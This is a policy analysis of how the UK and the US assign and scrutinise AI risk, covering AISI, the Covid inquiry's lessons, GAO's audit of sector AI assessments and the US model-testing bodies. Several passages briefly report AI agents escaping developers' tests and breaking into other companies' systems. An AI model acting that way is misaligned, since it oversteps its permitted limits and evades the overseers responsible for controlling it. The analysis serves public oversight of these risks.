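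A similar move from AISI could do more harm than one from ARIA, which does not test models or keep a risk register. Anthropic gives AISI access voluntarily and decides what it may test. A former AISI leader negotiating for the company would know which forms of access AISI valued most and where it would give way. Banning such moves would be a mistake, because people who expect to return to industry would not join AISI. Narrower rules would deal with most of the danger. They could bar AISI staff from testing a former employer's models for a year, and bar those who leave for an AI company from negotiating with AISI on its behalf for the same period. The government should also publish the conditions it sets when it approves a senior move, so that MPs can object before the person starts.

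A public body can have a conflict of interest even if nobody changes jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is investing in the lab. The credits will fund a lot of research, but officials who depend on them may find it harder to criticise the companies or support rules the companies dislike.

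### The UK compared with other countries

The Star calls AISI larger and better funded than its US counterpart, CAISI, comparing £360 million (about $480 million) for AISI with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares several years of British funding with one year of American funding. At the same exchange rate, AISI's annual £66 million is about $88 million, which is roughly nine times CAISI's funding rather than 48 times.

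Governments announced most of the other amounts below when they set the bodies up, and the amounts may have changed since. A dash means that the figure is missing here, though the body may publish one.

| Body | Host | Headcount | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | Over 100 technical experts (October 2026) | £66 million a year (mid-2026); a further £120 million announced (October 2026) |
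| US CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology | – | About US$10 million (2026) |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Over 125 (2025) | – |
| Canadian CAISI | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | – | C$50 million over five years (November 2024) |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | – | A$29.9 million (late 2025) |
| French institute, INESIA | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | Drawn from member organisations (2025) | – |
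| Japanese AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | – |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – | – |
| Singaporean AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | – | S$50 million for the whole centre (2022) |

The two headcounts cannot be compared directly. The British figure covers only technical experts, while the European one also includes lawyers, policy officials and administrators, many of whom work on enforcing the EU's AI Act. The EU office could therefore have more staff than AISI but fewer people able to test a model.

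The budgets are hard to compare because they cover different periods and activities. Canada's C$50 million averages C$10 million a year, and Singapore's funding was for a research centre that opened two years before the government made it the country's AI safety institute. The French institute brings together existing public bodies and is not a separate legal entity, so much of its cost falls on their budgets. Differences in access to computing power also distort the comparison. AISI has priority use of machines worth many times its annual budget, and an institute that had to rent similar capacity would look better funded than AISI even if it could do no more.

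## Who owns the risk, and who checks the owner

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Officials had studied the risk for years and written plans for it. By June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19 had passed 225,000. No AI risk has yet tested the government as severely, so the pandemic is the best evidence of how British foresight works when a department owns a risk and few people can challenge its judgement.

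Much of that evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. *Module 1 report*, by the inquiry's chair (Hallett, 2024), draws on more than 200 witness statements and testimony from 68 witnesses to explain how the UK had prepared.

### What went wrong before Covid-19

The planners had concentrated on influenza. Hallett accepted that flu was the biggest predictable threat from any pathogen, but she didn't think planning for it should have displaced planning for the others. Earlier in the century, coronaviruses had caused three of four serious outbreaks that did not become global pandemics.

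The government had one pandemic strategy, written in 2011, and virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived. The strategy focused too little on preventing the spread of disease, and officials had not prepared a system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that they could expand quickly.

The health department was also the wrong choice for lead government department. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that "too much was asked" of it early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. A health secretary has no authority to make the education department plan for closing schools, or the Treasury plan for paying people to stay at home. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett wrote that departments other than the Cabinet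 Office had limited ability to coordinate the whole of government.

Few people questioned the plans, and Hallett called the result "groupthink". Ministers often had no training in emergencies, heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. Their advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and faced little outside scrutiny.

She criticised the system for giving too little weight to a threat that scientists had already identified. But she agreed with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected the UK to be fully prepared for an epidemic of that size from an unknown pathogen.

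### What the government accepted

Hallett made ten recommendations. Ministers agreed "broadly" in January 2025 but avoided several of the main ones (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). Six of the ten bear most directly on who owns a risk and who checks the owner.

| Hallett's recommendation | What the government has done |
|---|---|
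| Abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies | Kept the model, but the Cabinet Office leads in whole-system catastrophes |
| Assess a range of scenarios instead of relying on reasonable worst cases | Widened pandemic planning to five routes of transmission, but still uses reasonable worst cases |
| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Held Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025 |
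| Report to Parliament on preparedness at least every three years | Marked the recommendation as closed by June 2025 |
| Have outside "red teams" attack the government's plans and advice | Had not marked it as closed in June 2025 |
| Create an independent statutory body for preparedness | Agreed with independent scrutiny in principle, without creating the body |

A whole-system emergency is one that affects so much of national life that no single department can manage it. The Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), published on 26 November, moves partway towards Hallett's position by describing the Cabinet Office's leadership in such emergencies. It also gives lead departments a common standard for assessing themselves. Self-assessment takes little effort and may make a neglectful department notice its gaps, but a department that has prepared for the wrong scenario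 can still rate its preparation highly.

### A chief risk officer

In 2021, before the Inquiry held its first hearing, the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The report criticised the government's "centralised and opaque" handling of risk, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, separate from any department and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. A standing council of experts would challenge the office and help set its direction. In a Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2023), the committee's chair argued that the government needed this to avoid complacency and groupthink.

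The Commons Public Accounts Committee also wanted a chief risk officer. The most senior officials in the Cabinet Office and the health department resisted the idea, and the committee concluded that these officials did not understand its benefits (Markson, 2022, *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*).

The UK Government (2023) answered that any change must not reduce the accountability of "those most responsible for managing risk". This worry is reasonable if an officer takes over other people's plans, because a minister could then blame the officer for a failure, but it is less convincing if the officer only inspects the plans. Chief risk officers at banks challenge lending decisions, and the managers who make the loans are still accountable for those loans.

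In January 2023 a minister told peers that the government had chosen not to create a new body but was addressing "the spirit" of the committee's recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). The government had appointed a head of resilience, set up a resilience directorate and revived a ministerial sub-committee. These changes could improve coordination, but everyone involved was a minister or worked for one.

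### An independent statutory body

Hallett called an independent statutory body the most important of her ten recommendations. It would advise all four governments in the UK, consult voluntary groups and local directors of public health, and make recommendations. Its supporters often compare it to the Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008. That committee reports to Parliament every year on the government's progress, and ministers have to respond. Westminster Brief records that in July 2026 a Labour peer suggested a similar body for defence and national preparedness that would be "marking the Government's homework".

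Such a body has two advantages over AISI and CAIRF: it can publish an unwelcome finding without asking a minister, and a new prime minister cannot abolish it by announcement.

Twycross (2025), speaking for the government in the Lords, agreed with the principle of independent scrutiny but wanted time to find a mechanism that complemented existing governance and had support in all four nations. In April 2025 the responsible minister, McFadden (2025), told Hallett that a review of resilience would address how to bring in more independent scrutiny. The eight expert panels that now challenge the national risk assessment partly meet this need, but they advise the officials who write it and do not report to Parliament. Nearly two years after Twycross spoke, the statutory body does not appear to exist.

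A better objection than the need for more time is that Hallett's proposal would add another organisation to structures she found "labyrinthine". She also meant ministers to simplify the rest of the system, and creating the new body without doing so could make things worse. The body would also have no power to make departments follow its advice, though the public would know what that advice had been.

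### A cabinet minister for resilience

In November 2026 another Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, made leadership its priority. Its report, *Are we ready?*, called the government complacent and the country underprepared. The report found dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected with one another. It recommended a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest civil service rank, and an annual statement to Parliament by the Prime Minister.

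Preparation costs money now for an emergency that may never happen, so it tends to lose to more immediate demands. A minister with no other job would have a reason to keep arguing for it. An earlier inquiry into the effects of climate change on infrastructure found no minister focused on the problem. Its chair, Margaret Beckett, was most disturbed by the lack of evidence that anyone was considering how several failures could combine into a "cascading" crisis, according to Civil Service World's *'Get a grip' on climate change national security risks, government told*. In 2026 the Lords committee similarly thought that most plans dealt with one emergency at a time and overlooked a "polycrisis", in which several happen together or set each other off. A flaw in an AI model that many essential services depend on could cause one.

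One objection is that people stop treating resilience as their own work once it becomes somebody else's separate job, a point Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office made to the same committee in July. A minister without a large department would also have little to bargain with if the health secretary or the Chancellor refused to cooperate. Nor could the minister independently criticise the country's preparedness, since that would mean criticising their own record.

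The government already uses the title of Chief Resilience Officer, but for a different job. It introduced five in a trial programme for Local Resilience Forums, the partnerships through which councils and emergency services plan together (UK Government, 2026). These officers can't settle a dispute between two Whitehall departments.

The proposals for a minister and a statutory body are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. The minister would give a cross-cutting risk a stronger owner, and the statutory body would check that owner. A chief risk officer could do some of both, depending on whether the post was inside or outside government. A witness told a parliamentary committee how two layers of checking might work for a new pathogen. Someone with real power outside the owner's department would oversee the owner, and independent experts answerable to Parliament would scrutinise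 both.

### Who owns loss of control now

Ordinarily, a department's permanent secretary, its top official, answers to the secretary of state, who answers to Parliament. For cross-cutting AI risks, this chain of responsibility ran through DSIT until July 2026.

The Cabinet Office is likely to take over ownership of the risk, but several people there could plausibly be in charge of it. They include Kanishka Narayan, Louise Haigh and Lord Vallance, as well as Ollie Ilott, the official who leads the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Narayan is the most natural owner because AI is his brief and he answers to MPs for it. If he is the owner, the government should name him in its published list.

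That list is out of date. The Cabinet Office removed an old guidance document from the list's web page on 26 November 2026, according to *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (Cabinet Office, 2011), but it did not update the list itself, which had not changed since August 2023. DSIT therefore still appears as the lead for telecommunications and space services, more than four months after it was abolished. Attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions on the same day that the page changed. Under the list, the Cabinet Office would support the response to any disruption of government services not covered elsewhere in it. An official at the department could at least have found out whom to call, but an official who knew only that AI agents had escaped would have found nothing relevant.

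Making the Cabinet Office the owner of the AI risk would solve one of the problems Hallett identified, because it has more authority over other departments than a health or technology ministry does. But the Cabinet Office also appoints the lead departments and sets the standards by which they assess themselves, so as owner it would be assessing itself against its own standard. Meanwhile, the Taskforce in the same building would be trying to spread AI through public services.

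The AI Cabinet Committee resembles Hallett's first recommendation, a single ministerial committee for all whole-system emergencies, chaired by the prime minister or their deputy. The AI committee can decide who owns a risk and make other departments help. But it covers only one technology, which it is also supposed to promote. Its members also run the departments that need outside challenge, so they cannot provide it themselves.

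### What an adviser can publish

AISI publishes many of its test results and research papers, and its staff value that freedom. But its directors are civil servants, so they need permission to release their advice to ministers. Their letter of 29 November became public because Andy Burnham decided to publish it. If he had kept it private, they could have continued to press him in meetings or resigned, but they could not have sent it to a newspaper without breaking the civil service code.

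Freedom of information requests are a slow alternative. Officials can withhold material about the making of policy if they judge that the public interest favours secrecy, and a requester can appeal. Information from the intelligence agencies is exempt without any such test, and this covers the NCSC because it is part of GCHQ. A joint warning from AISI and the NCSC would be more useful to ministers than one from AISI alone, but much harder for anyone else to obtain.

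The government's handling of an assessment of biodiversity loss shows what can happen to a secret warning. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had concluded that biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse threatened national security. The government released a redacted version in January 2026, only after the campaign group Green Alliance made a freedom of information request. In June the MP Adrian Ramsay asked what the government was doing about the findings and when MPs would see the full text. The minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to come back to him, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

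Burnham published AISI's letter within a day, and MPs were already questioning him about it. Researchers outside government could check its claims against the companies' figures and AISI's technical primer. They cannot correct a classified paper in this way, and its few readers may share the same assumptions, which is how groupthink survived among the pandemic planners.

But secrecy has advantages. A classified assessment can name a weakness in a particular water company or quote a source who would be in danger if identified. Those writing it can also be blunt without worrying about headlines. Publication also risks false alarms, and Hallett warned that people who hear too many become cynical and may ignore a serious one. The Lords committee was more confident about openness and told the government to "stop being squeamish" with the public, citing evidence that honesty would earn trust.

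Both can be right, because they address different mistakes. Officials can warn people of a danger without exaggerating how likely it is, as AISI's directors did when they called their own forecast highly uncertain. The government could require AISI to publish its main conclusion and its degree of confidence by a fixed date, and to keep details that would help an attacker in a classified annex. Ministers would have to give a reason for any delay. Without such a rule, the public will tend to hear the warnings that suit whoever is prime minister.

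### What outsiders can see

Parliament's select committees can question ministers and ask for documents. Officials who appear before them speak for their ministers, so a committee is unlikely to learn that an official thinks the minister is wrong. Committees also depend on the department's cooperation, as MPs found this year when AISI was slow to confirm a meeting.

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, has stronger rights. Its head decides what to investigate, and departments must let it see the documents it reasonably needs.

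| Who is checking | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Select committees | Published work, evidence from ministers and officials, and papers that departments agree to share | The AI risk register and private advice to ministers |
| National Audit Office | Documents that departments hold | Records that AI companies have never given to government |
| Outside researchers | AISI's publications, the National Risk Register and replies to information requests | The AI risk register, private advice and most company data |

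An NAO audit of the AI risk register would need no new law. Auditors could take a sample of entries and check whether each had a named owner, whether the owner had accepted the job, and how long a test result from AISI took to change anything. They could publish their findings without revealing the scenarios. This would test the handover from the centre to departments, where the UK's system is weakest. But the NAO is not allowed to question the merits of the government's policy objectives, so it could not say that the prime minister was wrong to rely on voluntary access to models. It also lacks the expertise to judge whether AISI ran the right test. A statutory body with technical staff could judge both.

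### Where the pandemic comparison fails

Groupthink, narrow scenarios and risk owners without enough authority could all affect how government handles AI risk, since these problems come from how officials work. Other parts of the comparison are much weaker.

Hallett's report lists 11 major epidemics and pandemics since 1889, with estimates of how many people each one killed. Planners who prepared only for flu had overlooked other diseases in that record. There is no similar record for loss of control of AI, so an expert panel can tell the government that its scenario is too narrow but cannot point to a past case that officials overlooked. More independent advice may therefore lead to more disagreement about AI without improving forecasts. The disagreement would still be useful if it stopped officials from planning for only one scenario.

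AI also differs from a virus in having a developer. During the pandemic, scientists in many countries could study the same pathogen and correct each other. But the company that built an unreleased AI model holds much of the important evidence about it, and has a commercial interest in how others interpret that evidence. An independent body with no right to see the evidence could end up checking the government's reasoning while missing the same facts as the government. The Covid-19 Inquiry could compel evidence, but only after the disaster. An independent body for AI risk would need some of that power before a disaster happens.

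An AI emergency could also leave less time to respond than Covid-19 did, because AI agents could do serious damage within hours. About 12 weeks passed between the first detection of Covid-19 in Wuhan and the order for people in Britain to stay at home. Officials could argue for days about who should lead and still have time to act, though with terrible consequences.

Hallett's three-year cycle for revising the national strategy would also be far too slow for AI. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can handle kept doubling every five months, it would grow almost 150-fold between strategies. A statutory body for AI would have to report at least once a year and be free to publish warnings between reports.

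Independent checks are more important for AI than they were for Covid-19, because the ministers now responsible for AI risk have also promised growth from AI.

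## The United States: risk assessment by sector agencies

In the United States, a federal agency is already responsible for the security of each essential service, so the government could ask those agencies to assess AI risks without creating a new unit. President Biden asked for these assessments in October 2023. The national auditor then examined every one, a check that the UK's AI risk register does not appear to have had.

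### Sixteen sectors, nine agencies

Federal policy recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, whose loss would seriously damage the country's security, economy or public health. Each has at least one sector risk management agency, the federal government's everyday contact for the companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure. Nine departments and agencies fill this role.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
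|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security with the Department of Transportation | Transport |
| Department of Defense | Defence industry |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
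| Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Agriculture with the Department of Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health care |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

The model is partly centralised, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads or helps to lead ten of the 16 sectors, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the work of the others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, CISA oversees partnerships between government and industry that include free security services and centres where companies share information about threats.

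A sector's lead agency is often not its regulator. The Department of Energy leads on energy, for example, but a separate commission approves the compulsory cyber standards for the main electricity grid. Lead agencies mostly offer expertise and help. Since January 2021 an Act of Congress has also required them to assess the risks to their sectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked how they had responded to the Act. Many told GAO that they already did related work, but the new activities they described included developing a basic ability to analyse risk. CSC 2.0 (2023), which continues the work of a cyber commission set up by Congress, judged the lead agencies' organisation, funding and focus inadequate. Some of them were therefore poorly placed to assess a new technology when Biden issued his order.

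### Ninety days to assess AI

Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the lead agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors and report to DHS within 90 days, and to repeat the assessment every year. CISA had to help them consider cross-sector risks. Late in 2023 it sent them a template and a list of three kinds of risk. The first was attacks that use AI, such as convincing messages that trick an engineer into revealing a password. The second was attacks on AI systems, such as feeding false data to software that balances a power grid. The third was failure in the design or use of AI, with no attacker involved.

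These categories cover most of what a utility would worry about, but the incidents of summer 2026 fit them badly. When an agent escapes from a developer's test and breaks into another company, nobody has chosen to attack, and the victim may not use AI. An agency that asked only how its sector used AI would probably have missed this danger.

The agencies met the deadline with 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections, which are part of the government sector. CISA compared the assessments. The agencies had found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, mostly in work that was already partly automated, and consistently expected attackers to use AI to improve their existing methods. DHS used the comparison to write safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, which it published in April 2024. The exercise was quick by government standards and gave CISA an overview of AI use across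 the economy that it could not easily have assembled alone.

### What the auditors found

GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* covers all 17 assessments. GAO began the review in February 2024 and published it that December. The auditors chose six steps from existing federal guidance on risk and checked the list with experts inside and outside GAO, including some at DHS. For each assessment, they marked whether each step had been completed fully, partly or not at all. They also interviewed officials and sent a questionnaire to the industry councils that work with the agencies.

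| Step | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 of 17 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 of 17 | – |
| Identify the risks, including threats, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | 0 of 17 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | All fell short |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | 1 not at all |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 of 17 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

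Most of the agencies' AI risk assessments described threats, weaknesses and possible harm, but only one of the 17 gave the likelihood that a threat would succeed. None combined likelihood with the size of the harm, so none could give a level of risk.

Suppose a water company faces two AI risks. A faulty AI system that doses chemicals would cause $200 million of damage, but only once in a thousand years on average. AI-written scam emails cost the company $100,000 about once a year. Judged by impact alone, the dosing system is 2,000 times more serious. Multiplying each loss by its yearly likelihood gives an expected loss of $200,000 a year for the dosing system and $100,000 for the emails, so the company should take both seriously. An agency with only the impact figures would give too much of its help to the dosing system, or at least could not justify how it divided that help.

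The lack of likelihood estimates also explains much of the last row of the table. The agencies listed sensible precautions, including backup systems, testing and switches to turn off a compromised AI system. But they had not worked out which risks were largest, so they had little basis for choosing precautions for each one. GAO describes one assessment that mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping a network reliable without naming any of them.

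The agencies had reasonable excuses, since they had 90 days, the uses of AI were changing as they wrote, and there was little past data. But the main cause of the gaps was probably the template, which did not include likelihood or a level of risk. Most agencies told GAO that they had followed it, so a weakness in the central guidance reappeared in nearly every sector. This suggests that the sector model still depends on a competent centre.

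GAO's review is also limited as evidence. The auditors checked whether the assessments included each step, not whether the judgements were right, so an agency could have passed with a badly mistaken estimate of likelihood. They also withheld the names of the sectors because the assessments might contain sensitive information, so the public cannot tell whether the one agency that estimated likelihood was responsible for the power grid, for example.

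GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly fix the guidance and template and share them with all the lead agencies. CISA had already issued an improved template in August 2024, which asked agencies to match precautions to uses of AI and to try percentages or rankings. GAO found that this version still did not adequately address likelihood. DHS agreed with the recommendation and expected to finish by 31 March 2025.

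### What outlived the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than two weeks before the second set of assessments was due. This removed the instruction to assess AI every year, and there appears to be no public record of a complete second round. The lead agencies kept their general duty to assess risk because it comes from the 2021 Act, which a president cannot cancel by order. They can include AI in their ordinary risk assessments, but no one is required to make them use the same method or deadline.

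Work on the wider system also slowed. In April 2024 Biden issued a memorandum on infrastructure security, NSM-22, that confirmed the 16 sectors and made CISA the national coordinator. The White House (2024) promised in the memorandum to share useful information, including relevant classified intelligence, with the people who run infrastructure. According to GAO, DHS paused work on the memorandum under an order Trump issued in March 2025, while the government reviewed its policy on infrastructure and preparedness.

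In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and DHS expected to finish correcting the template by 31 March 2027. That is two years later than it first promised and more than two years after the exercise lost its original mandate. GAO cannot make DHS finish, but it can keep asking about the work in public, which no one can do for the UK register.

The administration has since said it wants better measurement of risk in general. The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, argued that preparing for all hazards alike had "reached the limit of its utility" and called for targeted investments with clear measures of performance. That approach needs estimates of both likelihood and harm, which the AI assessments lacked. A new round of assessments with a better template would therefore fit the administration's policy.

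### US CAISI and the testing of models

In November 2023, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST to test frontier models, which the sector agencies were never meant to do. The UK launched its own institute the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024.

That November the institute set up and chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. Testers cannot answer some questions about a model without classified knowledge. For instance, they need to know how nuclear weapons work to judge whether a chatbot's advice on nuclear material is dangerous, and the people who know this work in the Department of Energy's laboratories. TRAINS brought them together with experts from defence, homeland security and health, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Four of the nine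 sector risk management agencies therefore had a direct link to the model testers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which leads on water, was not a founding member.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), according to NIST. It was renamed again in autumn 2026, after an order required the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

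NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads the government's unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses and compares American AI with that of adversaries. NIST does not mention the TRAINS taskforce there, but it tells the centre to coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, which was the taskforce's purpose.

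The centre's narrower focus resembles the one AISI has had since it was also renamed in 2025. The centre must also represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a duty with no British equivalent. AISI tests models jointly with the centre, so AISI's closest partner would have an official reason to oppose a British law requiring American developers to submit to testing.

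The centre's access to models has grown. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026 that allow the centre to test their models before and after release, and that the companies may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. The centre therefore has agreements with five of the leading American developers, though its budget is far smaller than AISI's.

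Its leadership has been much less stable. Chris Fall, who announced the May agreements as director, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, attributes the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The UK had moved AISI out of its technology department three months earlier, based on a similar argument about authority. Both governments have decided to bring the testers' findings closer to decision-makers, but neither has yet shown that this improves what happens after the findings are reported.

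### The order of June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a second, more secret centre for testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber attack, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The Treasury is the lead agency for finance, so a sector agency now helps decide how the country judges frontier models. The agencies for power and water have no equivalent role.

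The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing a model. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises companies to allow for up to 30 days of government access when planning a launch. But Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* emphasises that the order expressly gives no authority to license models or require permission to release them.

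The United States thus has an official threshold for deciding that a model needs special attention, which the UK lacks. The threshold is weaker than it looks because crossing it leads to a voluntary process. Voluntary arrangements can still have considerable force when the president takes an interest, as when AISI lost access to American models in September. But a company that complies under one president because it depends on federal contracts or fears a harsher rule may not comply under the next.

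The most useful part of the order for infrastructure operators may be Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws. It brings together AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies to find and fix flaws faster without duplicating work. CDO Magazine reports that the White House leads it in partnership with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department. The order also provides for better access to defensive AI tools for state and local authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. This access matters most for water systems, which local governments often run.

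On 29 September the White House announced a further order and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised the approach of working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Days later President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It will consult infrastructure providers, AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

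CISA has been absent from the public plans for this group. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the companies that run infrastructure. Their worry is well founded, because although intelligence officials know a great deal about foreign hackers, many of their warnings are classified, and few people at a small water utility have a security clearance. CISA has spent years building contacts with such utilities, and a Super Intelligence Force that ignored those contacts would have to build its own. The administration has not abandoned CISA, which still has a part in Gold Eagle and in the classified testing.

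### An attack on power and water in each country

Suppose a new model is much better than earlier ones at breaking into the computers that control pumps and electrical substations. In both countries, the model's developer and the government's central testers would probably notice first. The Department of Energy, the EPA and the British departments responsible for energy and water would be unlikely to discover it themselves. If criminals used the model before anyone had tested it properly, the first sign would be an intrusion at a utility.

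| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model is more dangerous | The former US CAISI; the Treasury, NSA and CISA in classified tests | AISI |
| Assess what it means for power and water | Department of Energy and EPA, with CISA looking across sectors | NCSC with AISI; the lead departments for energy and water; CAIRF for the AI risk register |
| Warn the operators | CISA, the lead agencies and industry sharing centres | NCSC, ministers and regulators |
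| Make the operators act | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for the main grid; EPA and the states for water | Ofgem for power; Drinking Water Inspectorate for water in England and Wales |
| Block the model's release | No federal licensing power | No power |

The American arrangement is strong for electricity. The main grid has compulsory cybersecurity standards, and the operators they cover must report serious incidents quickly. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order operators to take protective measures. The Department of Energy also runs national laboratories whose engineers understand both the grid and advanced computing, so it could turn test results into useful advice for substation operators.

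Cyber security is much weaker in the water sector. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems. Many serve a single small town, and some have no full-time computer security staff. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cyber security in their inspections of water systems. Several states and two water industry associations challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. The EPA can still issue emergency orders when an attack threatens public health, but it has struggled to make utilities prepare beforehand. In August 2024 GAO concluded that the agency urgently needed a strategy for cyber risks to water systems.

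The UK's job is simpler than that of the US because a couple of dozen companies supply water to almost everyone in England and Wales. The same network security regulations cover power and water, so regulators can order improvements and impose fines in both. The NCSC can also advise both industries about the same attack without working through two lead agencies. But the UK has no counterpart to the Department of Energy's laboratories, and a mistaken judgement by the NCSC or AISI would mislead every sector at once.

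Both countries therefore rely on a central body for a warning about a model. They differ more in how they then handle it. In Britain the warning would get fairly similar treatment in power and water, while in the United States its treatment would depend heavily on which lead agency received it. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CISA issued guidance to its staff on what its senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. This should help bad news from any sector reach those officials, but it cannot give the EPA more power over a water utility.

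### Where sector agencies help and where they fall short

The 2024 assessments support the claim that sector agencies know how people use AI. The agencies wrote them within three months, using a poor template, yet all 17 assessments described the uses of AI in their sector and 16 proposed ways to reduce the risks. The UK has published nothing comparable for the whole economy.

The American agencies' legal duties have also outlasted the political projects around them. A new president ended the AI exercise on his first day in office, but every sector still had an agency responsible for it. By contrast, when the UK abolished DSIT, it became unclear who was responsible for the AI risks that cut across departments.

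The clearest failing is that nobody could compare the results. The 17 assessments did not give levels of risk, so a minister or president with money for one precaution could not use them to tell whether AI posed a greater danger to hospitals, dams or banks. A better template, a common scale and more time could fix this. The uneven strength of the agencies would be harder to fix, since a common template does not give the EPA the staff or authority of the Department of Energy.

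The companies that develop AI also fit awkwardly into a system built around physical industries. In August 2026 a report recommended making AI a separate critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency, to protect models and data centres from cyber attacks that could spread to other sectors. Johnson (2026) notes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this would give the industry access to a range of federal services and resources. It would also give developers a permanent contact in government who already talks to power and water companies.

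However, the proposal is seriously limited because the sector system exists to protect an industry from harm and is much less suited to protecting everyone else from the industry's products. The harms it is meant to prevent include a hostile state stealing a model or a power cut stopping a data centre. A lead agency for AI could help OpenAI defend its computers, but the designation alone would not let the agency inspect an unreleased model or make the company report a model's escape. The designation might even make the agency reluctant to criticise companies whose cooperation it needed, a problem AISI already has. The designation would be more useful if Congress also required developers to tell CISA about dangerous capabilities and escapes, and required CISA to pass those warnings to every lead agency whose sector was exposed.

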